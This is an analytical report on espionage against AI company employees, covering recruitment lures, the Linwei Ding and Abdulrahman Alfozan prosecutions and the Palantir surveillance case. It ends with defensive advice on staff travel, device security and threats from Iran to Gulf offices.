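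Other experts argue that the known cases are only a small part of the total. Holden Triplett, who led the FBI's offices in Russia and China, told the San Francisco Standard that companies keep quiet even when they catch someone. He also estimated that there are more than 1,000 intelligence personnel in Silicon Valley. Antena 3's *Cel mai mare pericol pentru giganții tech nu sunt hackerii*, which retells a CNN report, likewise says that most companies prefer silence to admitting a weakness. Triplett now runs a security consultancy and may benefit from the alarm, but he is probably right that companies keep quiet. That would explain why the public hears of so few cases, but not why Google's own count went up, because employees' reports to Google don't depend on what the company tells the press.

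In an opinion column, *How Hollywood, Langley and The New York Times Turned an AI Bubble*, Peter Isackson (2026) calls the honey-trap account of Nvidia unsubstantiated and says it distracts from chip smuggling and from the way AI companies finance one another. The officials he distrusts may have intelligence he has not seen, but he is right that the public has seen very little of it.

Employees are probably reporting more suspicious encounters than they did a year ago, but the estimate does not show that spies are attempting twice as many seductions. Even if attempts had doubled, it would be hard to know how much that matters without the starting number. At a company of Google's size, an increase from four cases to eight would be a much smaller problem than an increase from 400 to 800.

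### Paid advice and eager investors

The approach with the most detailed public evidence is the fake consulting job. In June 2026 the Justice Department seized 13 websites of consulting companies that it said were fake and backed by suspected Chinese agents. According to an FBI affidavit, the people behind them had been setting up such sites since November 2023. They advertised vague consulting jobs on platforms such as Upwork and Wellfound, using stolen identities and AI-generated photographs. Recruits signed contracts and confidentiality agreements, wrote research reports for relatively large fees, and came under pressure to include "insider" information. The operators denied that any foreign government was involved. The affidavit is sworn evidence, but the agent who signed it has not been cross-examined.

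A few days earlier, the FBI, MI5 and the security services of Australia, Canada and New Zealand had published a joint bulletin, "Safeguarding Our Secrets". *Got a LinkedIn message from a recruiter?* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the bulletin blamed Chinese military intelligence for this kind of recruitment. According to a summary of the bulletin by the ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, a recruiter makes contact, requests an interview and asks for a written report, then moves the conversation to an app that he says is more secure. In some cases he offers hundreds or thousands of dollars, paid through a third party or in cryptocurrency. SlashGear's *The FBI Warns That Chinese Spies Are Using Job Boards Like LinkedIn* reports that once the conversation has moved, he asks for more detail and pays more for it.

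These websites targeted people with access to government secrets, and the Justice Department's account contains no evidence that they approached anyone at a frontier lab. But the method would work well on AI researchers. Investors already pay specialists by the hour to explain an industry, so an offer of $500 for a call about "trends in model training" would not seem strange. Researchers with the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found an earlier Chinese operation that used front companies to recruit federal workers who had lost their jobs. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the researchers said the operation was part of a campaign that also sought information about American corporate interests.

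An approach by foreign agents can end in prison for the person they target. Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, was sentenced to 20 years in 2019. The FBI and another American counterintelligence agency later made a short film of his story as a warning, according to The American Bazaar.

Investors can ask even more direct questions than consultants, because a founder who wants money expects to explain the technology. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, a US government agency, has warned start-ups about international pitch competitions backed by Chinese investors. TechSpot reports that these events often require entrants to share intellectual property and personal information. Mulvenon also warned about foreign venture capitalists who buy stakes in start-ups that receive defence funding. Lab researchers are most exposed when they are thinking of leaving to start a company,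 because they would largely be selling what they learned at the lab. Most foreign investors who ask them about it will have no connection to espionage.

### Job offers and talent programmes

A job interview is well suited to elicitation because the candidate wants to impress and the interviewer is expected to ask what she has built and how. AI researchers get many calls from recruiters, so another one will hardly stand out. A fake recruiter can learn something useful even if the candidate turns the job down, and a real recruiter from a foreign company can do the same without help from a spy agency.

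Chinese state talent programmes offer salaries, research money or laboratory space to people who do research abroad, in exchange for sending their knowledge to China, according to the Justice Department's description of the indictment of Linwei Ding. Ding, the Google engineer a jury convicted in January, had prepared an application to a Shanghai-based programme, in which he wrote that his company's product would help China build computing infrastructure that matched international levels.

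This reverses the usual order of recruitment. The state announces publicly what it will pay for, and people with access come forward and describe what they can offer. No officer has to cultivate them, and there may be no secret meeting for investigators to find. To the employee, the process looks like an ordinary grant application. Joining a foreign research programme is often legal, and many applicants will bring only their own expertise, but Ding committed a crime by taking Google's secrets.

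### Pressure through relatives

An employee with family in an authoritarian country can come under pressure without meeting a spy. His mother might mention on the phone that a polite official visited and asked about her son's work in California. The official doesn't have to threaten anybody, since the son will understand that there could be another visit. According to Constantin, Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join.

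There is little public evidence that foreign agents have approached AI employees outside the office. The Justice Department's *Recent Cases and Related Press Releases* lists prosecutions over what officials call transnational repression, in which governments harass people who live abroad. In one scheme, three defendants had pleaded guilty, and the fugitives included a Chinese prosecutor and a police officer. The cases show that states will pressure individuals in the United States, but their targets were people such as dissidents, whose position differs from that of AI engineers.

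Some Trump administration officials see AI companies' employment of Chinese nationals as a vulnerability in itself, according to Mint. Having relatives in China makes a person easier to threaten, but it isn't evidence that anyone has threatened them, let alone that they have given in. These employees are also less likely to report a visit from an official if their company treats them as suspects.

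### Intimidation

Prosecutors accuse Igor D'iu, a Russian man, of spying on Palantir's staff. The charges describe much rougher treatment of employees than a chat at a gym. D'iu pleaded not guilty on 24 November, according to the Russian news site Life.ru, and the court has scheduled the next hearing for 17 December.

On 3 September, prosecutors say, the alleged agent followed a female employee for nearly 30 miles as she drove from Palo Alto towards San Francisco. She took back roads and turned into a grocery store's car park, and he ran a red light to stay behind her. She called 911 and drove to a police station as instructed. CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm* adds that after local police contacted him, he changed his car and phone number, went to Nevada on his handlers' orders, and then came back to carry on.

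IBTimes UK's *FBI Reveals Chilling Alleged Russian Spy Plot Targeting Palantir Staff* reports that D'iu told police he had followed the woman because he found her attractive and wanted to ask her out. That would not explain why, according to the FBI, his messages included photographs and addresses of at least four employees, with instructions to pose as a food delivery driver and check that they lived there. According to The Insider's *Russian national arrested in California over surveillance of Palantir employees*, the FBI says he also had profiles of at least three employees that covered their relatives, careers, and strengths and weaknesses.

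The purpose of the operation is less clear. Prosecutors call it a plan to target and harass employees, but notes on people's strengths and weaknesses are what an intelligence officer would collect before trying to recruit them. D'iu's handlers also allegedly told him to place a laptop near the company so that they could use it remotely to collect information from employees nearby. But he chased an employee through a red light, which someone trying to gather information quietly would not have done. His handlers may have wanted to frighten her, or he may have been bad at the job. The Insider found that he had previously worked at fitness clubs and tattoo parlours, and investigators say that his handlers recruited him over Telegram. A state that hires people this way loses little when the police catch one of them, and by then it may already have the employees' home addresses.

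## What did the insiders who were caught or accused do?

An agent who befriends an employee hopes to turn that person into an insider. But no court has found that a foreign service recruited anyone in the cases of Linwei Ding at Google and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial.

Ding's case is weaker evidence of state espionage than it seemed in January 2026, when a jury convicted him on all fourteen counts. On 20 August the judge threw out the seven economic espionage counts but let the seven trade-secret theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

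### What prosecutors have to prove

To prove either economic espionage or trade-secret theft, prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly took, copied or kept a trade secret without permission. Information is a trade secret if its owner took reasonable steps to protect it and it is valuable because other people don't know it.

To prove theft, prosecutors must also show that the defendant meant the secret to profit someone other than its owner, such as a rival company in the same city, and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. To prove economic espionage, they must show that the defendant intended or knew that the crime would benefit a foreign government or its agents. Ding argued before his trial that the law could not apply to him because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria replied that the statute does not require government sponsorship, Courthouse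 News reported.

Theft is easier to charge than economic espionage. *Indictment* (2026), filed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, accuses three people in another Google case of conspiracy, theft, attempted theft and obstruction, but not economic espionage.

Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, an offense that depends on how someone obtained information, regardless of its value. Prosecutors must prove that he intentionally used, or tried to use, a device to pick up a conversation that the speakers could reasonably expect to be private. The conversation can be about any subject, and prosecutors don't need to show that he gave the recording to anyone. Federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, so it matters a great deal whether Alfozan was in the meetings.

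The maximum sentence is 15 years for each count of economic espionage, ten for each count of theft and five for interception.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in May 2019 as a software engineer to help develop its supercomputing data centres, a job that gave him access to confidential material. Prosecutors told the jury that he copied internal documents into Apple Notes and then uploaded them as PDFs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*. The PDFs went to a personal account on Google's cloud service. A PDF made from a note is a new file that need not carry the original's name or label, which probably made the copies harder for security software to recognise.

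Most accounts date the first uploads to May 2022 and say they continued for about a year. San Francisco News' *Former Google Engineer Linwei Ding Found Guilty Of Stolen AI Technology* (2026) reports that in June 2022 Ding began discussing a post as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, which Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) identifies as Rongshu. In 2023, while still working for Google, he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to train large AI models, and became its chief executive. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reports that he told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products.

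The first indictment cited more than 500 confidential files, a later one cited more than 1,000, and the evidence filled over 2,000 pages. The files covered Google's own AI chips, the networking cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This information could have helped a company short of advanced chips get more computing out of the hardware it had, though it did not include a trained model.

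Late in 2023 Ding applied to the Shanghai talent programme. According to the 2024 indictment, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building that December while Ding was in China, which made it look as though he was at work in the United States. The same month, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before he resigned on 5 January 2024. Federal agents arrested him in March.

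Google detected the copying, reported it and testified at the trial, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. But it had not stopped the engineer from downloading the files, which he did while still an employee, about nineteen months after the first uploads. By then he had been running another company for much of a year.

The first indictment charged Ding with four counts of theft, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven categories of secrets, with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. Ding's lawyers told the jury that the documents were not trade secrets. The jurors rejected that argument after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty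 of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In June Judge Chhabria refused to order a new trial, but he put off deciding whether prosecutors had proved that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government.

The judge eventually acquitted Ding of economic espionage. He wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government, and that nothing indicated Ding meant to hand the secrets to an official. By the last months of 2023, Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Atkins's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026) reports that the judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

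The judge's reading of the promises in Ding's talent-programme application seems better than the prosecutors', although the twelve jurors, who heard the same evidence, agreed with the prosecutors. Applicants to a state programme will naturally say that their work helps the state, just as applicants for research grants say that theirs will help society. Ding also applied months after most of the copying. The prosecutors' argument that the promises counted against him was still reasonable, since a government that gets better supercomputers surely benefits.

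On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today reports $25,000. The maximum sentence was ten years on each of the seven remaining counts. The Next Web noted that prosecutors could appeal against the acquittal, but would have to persuade a higher court that a reasonable jury could have convicted him on that evidence. They did not say at the time whether they would appeal.

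The case is still good evidence that an engineer can take a large part of a company's technical designs to a Chinese start-up, but it no longer shows that this engineer did so for the Chinese state.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had lived in the United States for about 15 years, according to his lawyers. Prosecutors' claims about what he did at OpenAI remain allegations.

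According to the criminal complaint, he used a productivity tool to look up OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. Between 24 and 30 September 2026, somebody using a chatbot account linked to his wife asked how to build a continuous audio recorder, connect it to Wi-Fi and encrypt its memory card. Gulf News' *OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device in executive meeting room* reports that some of the questions contained technical identifiers associated with the device OpenAI later found. Those identifiers would tie the account to this particular recorder, but they do not by themselves establish who was typing.

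Press accounts differ on when the recorder was installed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a summary of the Justice Department's announcement, reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's staff found it on or about 30 September, plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The complaint also says the company concluded that somebody had installed it on or about 28 September. Toilet paper concealed the device, which was about the size of a thumb. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* says a security sweep found it, but other accounts of the complaint say only that security staff did.

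The complaint says that on 5 October Alfozan entered the room, where he was not allowed to be, and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a recorder similar to the first, along with his wallet and identification. Two later reports say that security cameras filmed him planting the first recorder on 5 October, which cannot be right if OpenAI had found it five days earlier. The footage is better evidence that he knew where that recorder had been than that he put it there.

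OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and identify the employee who had planted it. It referred the matter to the FBI, whose agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October. OpenAI fired him the same day. Investigators could not yet read the encrypted memory card, but prosecutors could bring the interception charge without knowing whether the device had recorded any speech.

In a filing on 23 November, prosecutors said the former OpenAI engineer's personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026". They said he had AI-generated transcripts of some, and had sorted the files by date and renamed them by content. He also appeared to have uploaded at least some to Dropbox, they said, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).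 A prosecutor told the court the next day that one device had held 540 recordings.

If the dates are correct, the recorder was behind the television for only about two days, so it could not have made most of the September recordings from there. Alfozan would have had to use another device, or install this one earlier and move it. Prosecutors say that his phone held photographs of a second recorder and of television panels in other OpenAI rooms. On their account, OpenAI found the bug quickly but missed several weeks of earlier recording. An upload to Dropbox could be a way to pass files to someone else or an ordinary backup. Prosecutors have not said publicly that anyone else opened the files.

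The alleged Saudi contacts were frequent. Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the royal family about AI projects in the kingdom, and was in touch with the Saudi communications ministry. According to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), the royal wrote in May 2026 that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan answered "100", meaning he agreed. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, retelling a Fortune report, adds that investigators described access to a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs", and that he allegedly asked OpenAI's internal tool about the ministry as well as Humain.

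These messages look less sinister given his business interests. He was a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm, according to a CNBC story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), and the royal was apparently trying to recruit him for an AI project. An engineer thinking of a career at home would know people in the ministry. He might also want to know what OpenAI was discussing with it, which would give him a reason to listen in even if he didn't work for an intelligence service. Prosecutors left his motive open in October, writing that his conduct was criminal whether he meant to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both, according to AFP's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

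Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyer, David Rizk, wrote on 20 November that Alfozan "has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone. According to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, prosecutors told the court in mid-November that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Within about a week, they said that many of the recordings discussed "what may be trade secrets" and that they had found trade-secret material on his computer. They may have reviewed more files in between, or they may have meant that they could show he had the material but not what he intended to do with it.

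Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports that a grand jury indicted him on 27 October for interception alone. Prosecutors have said the investigation may lead to further serious charges, but that warning isn't evidence. Senior officials' statements have been less careful than the indictment. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats" in a statement about the arrest.

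### The dispute over his release

The main dispute so far has been over whether Alfozan should be held in jail until his trial. Prosecutors say that before his arrest he had bought a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His wife and baby flew out on 10 October on tickets that a Saudi military official had paid for. His lawyer at the time pointed out that he had an interview for US citizenship on 6 November, which would be unusual for someone planning to flee.

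On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to pay whatever bail the court set and to refuse him travel documents. The offer to pay hurt his case, since bail only discourages a defendant from fleeing if he would lose something by it. The United States also has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia.

Tse changed his mind on 24 November and set a $1 million bond, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan had to pay half, and three old friends guaranteed the rest, so this time people he knew stood to lose money. He also had to wear an ankle monitor, keep to a curfew and stay in northern California. Chhabria, who had presided over Ding's trial, had already questioned whether Alfozan should stay in jail unless the government disclosed evidence that might support a more serious charge.

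The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia still gave him the same reason to leave. The defence said he was complying with every condition and would not flee. The hearing was set for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). KQED and Focal News published their reports before the hearing, so they do not give its outcome. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

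### Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, passed users' private information to Saudi Arabia, and a jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as its agent. The foreign-agent law punishes people who work in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general. Prosecutors using it must prove the relationship with the government, but not that the information was a trade secret. Chhabria found that relationship missing in Ding's case, and prosecutors have not charged it in Alfozan's.

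Abouammo appealed, and by January 2026 his case had reached the Supreme Court. AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reports that a second Twitter employee, Ali Alzabarah, faced similar accusations but left the country before prosecutors could charge him. Prosecutors cited his departure in a filing on Alfozan, which helps explain why they have fought so hard over Alfozan's bond. Alzabarah's departure is a fair reason to worry about flight in general, but it isn't evidence of what Alfozan would do.

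### Why the known cases may mislead

All three men had passed their employer's hiring process and had a reason to be in the building. Ding did not need expensive equipment and, by the prosecution's account, neither did Alfozan. Ding used a note-taking app and a cloud account, and the recorder at OpenAI was a small circuit board that hobbyists use. Both men also had business interests in another country that might have earned them more than staying loyal to their employer. No public account of either case describes model weights leaving the company.

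The known cases probably overrepresent careless people with a start-up on the side, because inept thieves are more likely to get caught than skilled ones. Examples are a thief whom the judge calls "feeble" and a man who leaves his wallet in a bag with a recorder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten amateurs and ten trained spies are stealing from AI companies, and that each amateur has a 50 percent chance of getting caught while each spy has a five percent chance. On average, five amateurs and 0.5 spies would be caught, so amateurs would make up about 90 percent of the known cases but only half of the thieves.

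An insider who is caught may still never become a known case. Companies have a reason to keep quiet, because a trade-secret trial requires them to explain in court what the secret was and how well they had protected it. An intelligence agency may want to keep watching a spy, or may be unable to use its evidence without revealing the source. Some suspects leave the country before they can be arrested, as Alzabarah did.

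Prosecutors' choices about which cases to bring then affect which countries appear in the record. At a hearing in April 2025, Judge Chhabria said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If he was right, a count of prosecutions will overstate China's share of the thefts, because similar thefts for companies in friendlier countries may never reach a court. He offered this as a suspicion, and nobody has published the cases that prosecutors turned down.

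The known cases also overrepresent leaks that leave a trace. Investigators could find Ding's uploads, and they say they found Alfozan's audio files. A researcher who remembers a training method and explains it to a new employer abroad may do as much damage, but prosecutors would have much less evidence to show a jury.

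## How do companies protect staff who travel or work away from the office?

Much of the advice AI companies reportedly give their staff is about what to wear, where to sit and whom to drink with. OpenAI tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to use privacy screens on public transport, according to unnamed people in the Mint story. Company leaders have also warned them that outsiders may eavesdrop in cafes or offer money for information. Some of the unnamed people said employees get frequent reminders, including on the messaging service Slack.

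Anthropic bans almost all goods with its logo and reminds employees to hide their badges when they leave the office, according to World Journal, which retells a New York Post article. The New York Times found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all issued advice to staff this year, IANS reports. The advice included avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars, but it is unclear which company gave which advice.

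The companies have said much less on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company has a security team with experience in physical security, insider risk and information security. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its share offering that it had spent $2.7 million on personal security services for employees, including its chief executive. Neither statement confirms any rule about logos or bars. But the press accounts broadly agree, and the rules they describe are ordinary, so there is little reason to doubt them.

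British companies received very similar advice years ago in a booklet called *Smart Traveller*, from a government centre that reported to MI5. The Irish Independent's *Honeytraps warning under 'new Cold War'* reports that the booklet warned staff in Russia and China that heavy drinking, gambling and "flirtatious liaisons" could expose them to blackmail. The booklet also advised against wearing shirts and caps with a company logo, because they give strangers an easy way to start a conversation, according to Postimees' *Briti luure käsiraamat hoiatab Venemaal ja Hiinas tegutsevate ettevõtete töötajaid spionaaži eest*. Hiding the logo helps against a stranger looking for anyone from OpenAI, but not against a spy who has already found an employee's name on a research paper and her photograph on LinkedIn.

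### Before a trip

The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center and its partners in Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand have common advice for technology start-ups, which the center describes in *Secure Innovation*. Britain's National Protective Security Authority offers its own version, also called *Secure Innovation* (2023). The FBI, the Australian government and several British universities provide more detailed travel procedures. There is little public evidence of how closely frontier AI labs follow any of this guidance.

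A company first has to decide whether the employee should go at all. NPSA's *Trusted Research Countries and Conferences* (2024) tells academics that a conference's location can greatly affect the risk. An earlier edition, published by NPSA's predecessor, CPNI, adds that nationals of countries with weaker legal rights may be more vulnerable when they travel, and asks managers to look after staff who might come under duress. For example, a researcher with Chinese citizenship who attends a conference in Beijing may face pressure that a British colleague would not. CPNI presents this as a reason to protect the researcher, which is a better approach than treating them with suspicion.

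The next step is to prepare the traveller. The FBI's *Safety and Security for the Business Professional Traveling Abroad* recommends getting a risk assessment for the country, leaving emergency contacts with family and hosts, registering the trip with the State Department and writing down the embassy's number. The brochure is dated (it recommends traveller's cheques), but its main advice, to leave behind any information the trip doesn't require, is still sound. The Defense Security Service's *Foreign Travel Vulnerability*, a leaflet for American defence contractors, tells them to attend a security briefing before they leave and to post nothing about the trip on social media until they are back.

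The employee then collects a loaner device, a laptop or phone that the company issues for one trip with little data on it and wipes afterwards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Travelling Overseas With Electronic Devices* (2021) describes how to prepare one. Technicians record its serial number, install the latest security updates and remove every account and function the traveller does not need. They encrypt the disk, require a password before the laptop's operating system starts, and make sure they can locate and erase the device remotely. They can also put tamper seals over the disk bay and ports and teach the traveller how to inspect them.

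The centre recommends new accounts as well as new devices, and the accounts are probably more important. If an engineer logs in to a clean laptop with her usual account, a thief who steals the laptop can reach everything she can reach from her desk. The company can limit a temporary account to the slides and files she needs that week.

Some employers ban staff from taking ordinary work laptops to certain countries. Queen Mary University of London's *Travelling to high risk country* applies this ban to professional staff and has a list that includes Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. British civil servants have to check their department's policy first, because they may not be able to take official devices to some countries, according to UK Government Security's *Travel Securely this Summer*.

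### During a trip

Travellers may lose control of their laptops at the airport. The University of Bath's *Keeping information safe when travelling on business to high risk destinations* advises staff to be ready to unlock their devices for immigration officials, who may confiscate a device that stays locked. Some countries do not admit encrypted devices. Democracies have similar powers. Certain British authorities, for example, can lawfully make people decrypt their devices, according to the University of Exeter's *Cybersecurity & Travel Guidance*.

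If border officials demand access to a device, the traveller should unlock it, even if she has signed confidentiality agreements. In *General advice on taking equipment abroad*, Britain's Ministry of Justice tells staff never to put themselves in danger to protect a device, because no loss of data would justify an injury or imprisonment. An AI lab's laptop might hold more valuable information than a ministry's, but that is a reason to leave it at home rather than to expect staff to resist officials. The traveller should note how long the officials had the device and tell her company as soon as she safely can. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises treating any device that foreign officials took out of sight as potentially compromised.

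Business travellers have told the FBI that somebody searched their hotel rooms while they were out, sometimes without trying to hide it. Foreign security services also have well-established contacts with hotels, so the FBI does not consider the safe in a hotel room adequate protection. Travellers therefore have to take their laptops with them when they go out. They should keep passwords and login tokens separate from the laptop, so that a thief who steals it doesn't get everything needed to log in.

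The FBI advises travellers to avoid Wi-Fi networks if they can, because security services control some of them. A traveller who has to use one can connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts everything that passes between her laptop and the VPN's server. This stops whoever runs the Wi-Fi network from reading her traffic, but it does not protect her if somebody has tampered with the laptop. To prevent such tampering, the Australian guidance rules out public USB charging points, borrowed chargers and gifts of electronic equipment, and warns against letting a stranger charge a phone from the laptop.

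Before a sensitive meeting, participants should switch off their phones and laptops and move them well away, because a compromised phone can act as a microphone. If a new acquaintance asks about confidential work, the FBI recommends politely changing the subject. This is easier for an employee who has prepared a dull answer.

Staff who travel need to know whom to call if a device is lost or behaves strangely. The company's security staff handle these cases, and the FBI also advises reporting a stolen device to the nearest US embassy or consulate. An engineer in Singapore would get little help from a phone line staffed only during California office hours.

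### After the return

A debriefing should cover the people a traveller met as well as the equipment they took. The FBI asks travellers to report anything unusual to their security officer and to the bureau, and warns that foreigners often get in touch after the visitor has gone home. A second debriefing a month later might therefore pick up contact made since the first.

Technicians wipe the device and reinstall its software. If the company wants to know whether anyone tampered with it, they need to examine it first, because wiping can destroy the evidence. If they suspect tampering in the firmware, the low-level software that starts a computer and can survive a wipe, the Australian guidance recommends using the machine only for work that puts no sensitive data at risk. The guidance warns that scrapping devices is expensive, but a frontier lab should be able to afford a new laptop.

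The company also changes the passwords and other credentials that the traveller used, and retires any login token that left her possession. Security staff then watch for failed logins with the old credentials. If somebody tries the old password a week after the change, either the traveller has forgotten the new one or a thief has the old one. Calling her will usually show which.

### An engineer whose laptop is copied

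In an invented example, an engineer flies abroad for seven days. At the airport an officer makes her unlock her laptop, takes it into another room and copies the disk. She is busy and a little ashamed, so she reports it only when she gets home. One file on the disk is a credential that proves to the company's systems that she has already logged in.

If the credential is valid for 30 days and the company revokes it when she returns, the thief can use it for seven days. If it expires eight hours after she logs in, he can use it for eight hours at most. If she never reports the incident, the thief could use the first credential for up to 30 days, while the second would still expire after eight hours.

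If an employee phones the company within two hours of a theft and it revokes her credential immediately, the thief can use the credential for at most two hours, even if it was set to expire much later. A quick report can therefore do more good than a short expiry, but the company can set the expiry itself and has to rely on the employee to call.

The eight-hour limit works only if the thief cannot renew the credential. Many systems store a second, longer-lived credential on the laptop to spare people repeated logins, and a thief who copies it can use it to renew access. The company can prevent this by requiring, for each renewal, a physical security key that the engineer keeps in her pocket. If the officer also installed spying software, it could still capture a new credential every time she logged in.

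Neither arrangement protects the files already on the disk or the information the engineer remembers, and both leave her in the country for another week. In eight hours, a thief who knows what he wants could also download about 360 gigabytes over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second, which is far more than most engineers' documents take up.

### Homes, cafes and customers' offices

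Loaner devices are meant for occasional trips, but many employees take their work home every evening. Jeremie Harris, the chief executive of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, said that lab employees were taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks and "just hacking away on them" (The Washington Times, 2024). He had interviewed insiders at several leading labs and did not say which ones had the problem. The recent warnings about cafes suggest that the companies now take the risk more seriously, but they don't show that employees have stopped working there.

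The advice about screens fits the Palantir case, in which prosecutors allege that a man photographed employees' laptops in cafes near the office. A privacy screen makes a display hard to read from the side, but it does not stop someone directly behind from reading it or someone nearby from overhearing a phone call. It is safer to make confidential calls only from the office or a closed room at home, and to lock the laptop whenever it is out of sight.

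Families need some of the same advice. JPT Security, a San Jose company, told the New York Post that people invent all kinds of reasons to approach executives, employees or their relatives, World Journal reports. The father of an Anthropic employee told the paper that he reminds his son to be careful. He said that his son and his son's colleagues hardly discuss work after hours, and that his son finds it hard to know whom to trust at parties or on dates.

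Engineers who work at a customer's office have less control over their surroundings. The FBI tells travellers never to log in to their company's network from someone else's computer and to treat anything that passes through such a machine as compromised, even if it is encrypted. This rule is easy to follow in a hotel's business centre, but much harder when a bank or ministry has hired the engineer to work on its own machines.

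A sensible compromise is for the engineer to use the customer's computers only for the customer's work and her company laptop for everything else. Moving files between them on a USB stick would undo this separation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises against reusing a storage device after plugging it into another organisation's equipment, and notes that scans cannot detect all malware. As a guest, the engineer also cannot decide who sits in on a meeting, and her employer wants the customer to renew the contract. If the two companies agree on the security rules before she arrives, she won't have to argue about them alone.

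### Foreign offices and the war in the Gulf

A company with staff based abroad, in Dubai for example, has to decide what the whole office there may access, because loaner laptops only suit temporary visits. Local law should affect that decision. CPNI asks managers to check whether colleagues abroad know the export-control and national security laws of the country they work in. The University of Exeter warns that some countries have strict laws that oblige individuals to help the authorities. An employee who lives in such a country may not be able to refuse, so being unable to open the files an official wants protects both her and the company.

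Staff in the Middle East faced a more immediate danger in 2026, when drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Another strike damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, and Halverson, in *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers highlight tech’s exposure*, attribute the attacks to Iran. Six months later Amazon said it could not bring some of the damaged sites back into service, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026).

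Iran also threatened employees directly. Its news agency Tasnim published a list of possible targets, including the Gulf offices of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. On 16 March the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a powerful Iranian military organisation, told employees of American companies in the region to leave their workplaces at once, according to HotNews.ro's *Mesajul amenințător al Iranului pentru companiile americane din Orientul Mijlociu*. On 31 March it named 18 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as "legitimate targets", HR Grapevine (2026) reports. The Guard said it would strike these companies if Iran's senior commanders were targeted, according to i24NEWS's *IRGC threatens strikes on US tech giants across the Middle East*.

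The threats resumed in November, when the Iranian agency Mehr threatened Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX with an AI-generated video of exploding offices, according to the Greek news site iefimerida.gr (2026). Three days later Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran would target American companies' data centres in the Middle East if Washington resumed military action, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East*. Some of this is propaganda, but employers cannot dismiss it after the strikes on Amazon.

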